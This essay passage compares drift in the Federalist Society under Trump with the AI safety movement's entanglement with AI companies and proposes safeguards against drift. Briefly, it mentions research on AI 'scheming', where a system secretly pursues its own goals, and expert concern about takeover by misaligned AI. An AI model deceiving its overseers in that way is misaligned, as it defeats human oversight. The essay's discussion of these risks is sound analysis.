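On 6 January 2021 John Eastman, a law professor who led one of the Society's practice groups, urged a crowd of Trump supporters to pressure Vice President Mike Pence into refusing to certify Trump's election defeat. Two days later Jeremy Rosen, a former president of the Society's Los Angeles chapter, emailed the Society's leaders. He asked them to remove from leadership anyone who had taken part in what he called an attack on the rule of law, and to deny such people the Society's platforms.

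The commentator in Hot Air had already argued that the movement's respect for legal texts and institutions stopped Trump from overturning the election. Even judges Trump had appointed rejected his appeals, which gives this argument some support. But Trump's evidence of fraud was so weak that a judge didn't need to be committed to originalism to reject it.

The Society itself stayed out of the dispute, which angered people on both sides. In November 2023 Luttig, the lawyer George Conway and the former congresswoman Barbara Comstock wrote that it had "conspicuously declined to speak out" against Trump's legal excesses. The same year Russell Vought, later Trump's budget director, said the Society "doesn't know what time it is". He meant that elite conservative lawyers had failed to fight when Trump needed them.

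Ilya Shapiro, a longtime practice group leader, says that both complaints misunderstand the Society's purpose, which is to hold debates and help lawyers develop, and that plenty of other groups do advocacy. This fits the founders' decision to keep it neutral. But neutrality also serves leaders who want to protect the organisation, as Michels would expect. The legal journalist David Lat thought the Society's choice of the Trump ally Harmeet Dhillon as keynote speaker at a conference in May 2025 showed that it was still "very concerned about access". An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether silence in a crisis comes from principle or from self-protection.

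### Trump's attack and the judges' answer

Later that month a federal trade court blocked most of Trump's tariffs, and he blamed the Federalist Society and its former executive Leonard Leo (ABA Journal's *Trump blames the Federalist Society and Leonard Leo for tariffs ruling*). Shapiro points out in the Washington Examiner's *The state of the conservative legal movement is strong* that none of the judges who ruled against the tariffs had ties to the Society. The day before he criticized the Society, Trump had chosen his former personal lawyer Emil Bove for an appeals court. The New York Times' *Trump, Bashing the Federalist Society, Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025) describes Bove as a loyalist without deep ties to the conservative legal movement.

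Bove turned out to be unusual. By May 2026, all the other appeals court judges confirmed in Trump's second term had appeared at a Society event, according to The Gavel (2026), a newsletter about the courts. One source told the Washington Examiner (*Inside Trump's judicial machine as he takes tighter control of nominations*, 2026) that about 80 percent of the nominees would have fit in with those of Trump's first term. Mike Fragoso, a former Senate aide who knows some of Trump's outside advisers, said that smart young conservative lawyers are all in the Society, so "it's sort of the same basket of apples".

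Fragoso did notice a "slight preference" for people with personal ties to Trump. Trump has nominated two more of his own lawyers to appeals courts, and Collins (2026) argues in *The Surest Path to a Federal Judgeship* that working for him is now the best route to the bench. The Society's success may be part of the reason. So many candidates are now members that a president learns little from membership, and one who wants loyalty will look for it directly.

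How sitting judges rule is better evidence of fidelity than nominees' attendance records. In April 2025 all three of Trump's Supreme Court appointees joined an order that stopped the government from deporting a group of alleged gang members. In February 2026 two of them, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, were in the 6–3 majority that struck down Trump's global tariffs. That June the Court held that nearly all children born on American soil are citizens, and the Federalist Society's *The Future of Birthright Citizenship* (2026) took up the ruling for debate.

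In late September 2026 Trump told Time magazine that he regretted appointing the three. He said he had given them "the position of a lifetime" and they "voted against me too often". Reuters' *Trump says he regrets nominating Supreme Court Justices Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh* (2026) also quotes him saying that he wanted good decisions from them, not loyalty. By George's test, the tariff ruling counts in favour of Gorsuch and Barrett, because it denied a president of their own party something he badly wanted.

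Other decisions favored Trump. His appointees supported presidential immunity, and in 2025 Barrett wrote the opinion limiting trial judges' power to block his policies. Shapiro counts these rulings among the movement's successes, while critics see them as proof that it has surrendered. People who disagree about what the Constitution means will not agree on whether a ruling was faithful to it.

The Society and the administration have also stayed close in public. At the Society's 2025 convention, which Bloomberg Government's *Conservatives Take a Victory Lap at Federalist Society Event* (2025) described as a celebration, a senior transportation official told members that "the tide has turned". In November 2026 Justice Samuel Alito told a Society dinner that some lower-court judges had "gone far astray in abuse of their powers". *Supreme Court’s Alito slams judges who dared defy Trump* (Yemi,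 2026) notes that he said nothing about Trump's calls to impeach judges who had ruled against him.

So the network seems to have held firm in some of the cases that mattered most to Trump, while the organisation avoided criticising him and he added a personal test to its credentials. Willis (2026), in *The Conservative Legal Movement’s Post-Election Crashout Is Here, and It Is Spectacular*, accuses several appeals court judges of "auditioning" for the Supreme Court in their opinions. Willis is openly hostile to them, but the accusation is partly testable because Democrats will control Senate confirmations from January 2027, and judges will then gain much less by pleasing Trump. If those judges' opinions become less partisan, ambition was probably part of the explanation. If they don't change, the judges may believe what they write, or they may be waiting for the next Republican president.

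### Between safety groups, government and companies

The AI safety movement has a different problem, because the companies it wants to restrain are also its best-paying employers. Transformer puts the average stipend for a computer science doctorate at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. The companies can also offer access to the most advanced models, which many researchers think they need to do relevant work.

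People move among AI companies, funders, non-profits and government. METR has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from funders such as Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's non-profit. Christiano, who later joined the American testing institute, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's reporter heard that people generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet was reporting on a network it belongs to.

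There is little good data on how many alumni of these programmes go on to work for AI companies. MATS and Horizon report how many work in AI safety or policy, but those figures do not show how many work for the companies. Both programmes could publish each graduate's type of employer after two, five and ten years. Officials would then know how many of their advisers might soon want a job from a company they regulate, although a steady flow from government to companies would not prove that anyone's judgement had changed.

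### Restraining the companies or joining them

People who take safety jobs at AI companies usually argue that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so people who worry about it should be involved. Others reply that the job changes the people who take it, or that a respected safety team helps a reckless company look responsible. The dispute grew much more intense in the autumn of 2026.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports that month, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published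 *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three feared that news of the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, safety staff still at OpenAI now have less power to restrain the company.

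Anthropic's critics point to its decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally. The organisers of November's statement against the company cited that decision, and had gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included people who want AI to develop faster, so they did not all object for the same reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still favours restraint that binds every leading company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. That position may be a reasonable response to competition, but it is also much more convenient for Anthropic than pausing alone.

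Some evidence favours the people who stay at AI companies. An internal revolt helped persuade OpenAI's president to drop his second large gift to a super PAC, and more than a thousand company employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Leading alignment science at Anthropic has evidently not stopped Evan Hubinger from worrying. He still publicly puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he thinks current models pose little danger. But none of this shows how the companies would have behaved without such staff.

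Opinion surveys inside the companies would not settle the question on their own. If 60 people on a team of 100 researchers think their employer is moving too fast, and 30 of them resign, the worried share falls from 60 to 43 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. Separating the effect of resignations from the effect of the job would require surveying the same people before they joined, while they worked there, and after they left.

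Resignations can also weaken the remaining critics by leaving them with fewer allies in the next argument. But a threat to resign is only useful if people sometimes carry it out. Bengio's advice therefore makes the most sense for people who have already tried and failed to change a decision, and the least for someone who can still stop a dangerous project.

### A close-knit field

A movement can also drift from its founding goals because everyone in it makes the same mistake. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the field creates and spreads its beliefs through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have turned several overlapping groups into a single epistemic community, with roots in effective altruism and the study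 of existential risk.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the debates on the movement's forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. At each step she learns from people who share much of her outlook. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims, because it combines moral convictions with factual claims.

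Their account shows how beliefs could become uniform, but it does not measure how uniform they are. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. Many of the experts thought a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, but they disagreed on many other important questions. The two findings are compatible, because people who read the same forums can disagree fiercely about the questions discussed there and still rarely ask whether those are the right ones to discuss.

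Personal ties make this more likely. Transformer describes researchers in a few cities who live with, date and work alongside one another. It also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from about fifty years ago. In the ape studies, people who hoped to find language read too much into what they saw, and worried researchers could do the same with a chatbot's odd behaviour. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously, so it calls for stricter evidence.

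The field could protect itself by having outsiders check its work, but this appears to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a pilot study, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. Nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the confidence interval still puts the true share of papers citing such a check below 28 percent.

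Navaie proposes a code with eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of uncertainties. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against it. Some details could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so the code has four levels of disclosure, which would let a reviewer check material that the public never sees. Navaie recognises that a laboratory which adopts the code alone will publish more slowly than its rivals, and looks to institutions to get everyone to adopt it together. A large funder could do this by paying for replication and choosing replicators from outside the movement.

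### When compromise looks like betrayal

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft, nearly 300 pages long, would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI, with better enforcement, and given the government's testing centre more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted.

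Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First's super PACs, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the ads left out the bill's safety provisions and emphasized its alleged links to murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not a neutral source, but he thinks the groups' strategy was reasonable.

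In his account, they believed that public concern was growing and that they would get a better offer if they waited. They also had to consider their allies, the trade unions, child safety campaigners and populists who had helped defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws. Most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

Two people with the same goal could disagree about such a deal. Suppose the draft would achieve 60 percent of what they both want, and the alternative is to wait for a law that would achieve all of it. Waiting is better only if the chance of getting that law is above 60 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 80 percent will think the deal concedes too much, while someone who puts it at 40 percent will think that rejecting it gives up protection they could have had. If AI becomes dangerous soon, the harm from delay raises the threshold.

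A safety group whose advertisements never mention a bill's safety provisions may be talking to voters about what they care about, as campaigners normally do, or it may have started to put its allies' goals before its own. The advertisements would look the same in either case. The group could help its supporters tell which is true by publishing, before negotiations start, what it would need in exchange for accepting a law that overrides state laws. Supporters could then check whether it later rejected a deal that met those terms or accepted one that did not.

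The Democrats' victory in November has made waiting look wiser than it did, and Leicht thought the original draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who wants to try an unusual compromise will remember what happened to Trahan.

### What if the founders were wrong?

Staying faithful to a founding goal is good only if the goal is worth pursuing. By Peter Haas's standard for epistemic communities, an AI safety group would be failing if it kept demanding the same policies after learning that they did not work, however loyal it was to its founders.

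A broad purpose, such as preventing severe harm from AI, should outlast any policy, but it must still rule out some policies. If a group can describe both a ban on AI development and a faster race as ways to prevent harm, nobody can tell whether the group has drifted from its purpose.

People who join AI companies are a difficult case because they gain new information and a new salary at the same time. An engineer who becomes less worried may have seen safety methods work better than outsiders realise. She may also have started to think like her colleagues, or to care about the value of her shares. It would help if she wrote down, before taking the job, what evidence would make her more or less worried. A friend could compare that list with the reasons she gives a few years later.

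Even with forty years of hindsight, it is hard to tell whether conservatives turned against Chevron out of sincere learning, because they had seen how agencies used deference and also disliked many of the results. The best evidence of sincere learning is that people accept the new principle when it hurts their own side, as the tariff ruling hurt a Republican president.

### Safeguards against drift

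| Safeguard | Where someone has tried it | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal debate | Federalist Society panels | Uniform belief | Members argue but never decide when somebody has gone too far |
| Written principles | Anthropic's promises to pause | Gradual retreat that nobody notices | The people bound by the promise can rewrite it |
| Outside review | The Horowitz Report on conservative law firms | Leaders protecting a failing organisation | Reviewers come from the same circle, or cannot see the evidence |
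| Closing date | The Olin Foundation | Later staff redirecting the money | Good work stops, and a new donor redirects the field |

Debate takes few resources and attracts thoughtful people. Wesley Hodges, formerly of the conservative think tank American Compass, praised the Society for devoting one of its conventions to private power, a topic that reopened questions that had seemed settled in its 1980s coalition. The AI safety movement could hold more of its debates in public. Leicht would rather see safety groups oppose one another in Congress than unite behind weakly held beliefs, and he wants donors to support groups more independent of the movement's main organisations. Such groups would be harder to coordinate, which he accepts in exchange for wider influence.

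Written principles are useful mainly because they make changes visible. Anthropic could drop its promises to pause, but not without critics noticing. Stronger principles would require a company or think tank to give several months' notice before weakening a commitment, explain its reasons, and get the consent of people who do not profit from the change. The principles should not be too rigid, because expectations about AI have often been wrong.

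Outside review worked for the conservative legal movement because donors acted on Michael Horowitz's criticism. AI safety has fewer people who are both informed and independent. METR's reviewers understand the AI companies partly because some of them used to work at those companies. Anthropic has also kept much of METR's evidence from the public. A review panel could combine such specialists with people from aviation safety or medicine, who would know less about AI but have no career in the field to protect.

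Closing dates work better for donors than for think tanks or fellowship programmes, which lose experienced staff as the end approaches. They also suit a donor who expects the crucial years to come soon, but if the donor is wrong about the timing, the money will run out just when the network needs it. A less drastic rule would close the organisation after ten years unless a panel with no stake in its survival decides that it is still needed for its original purpose.
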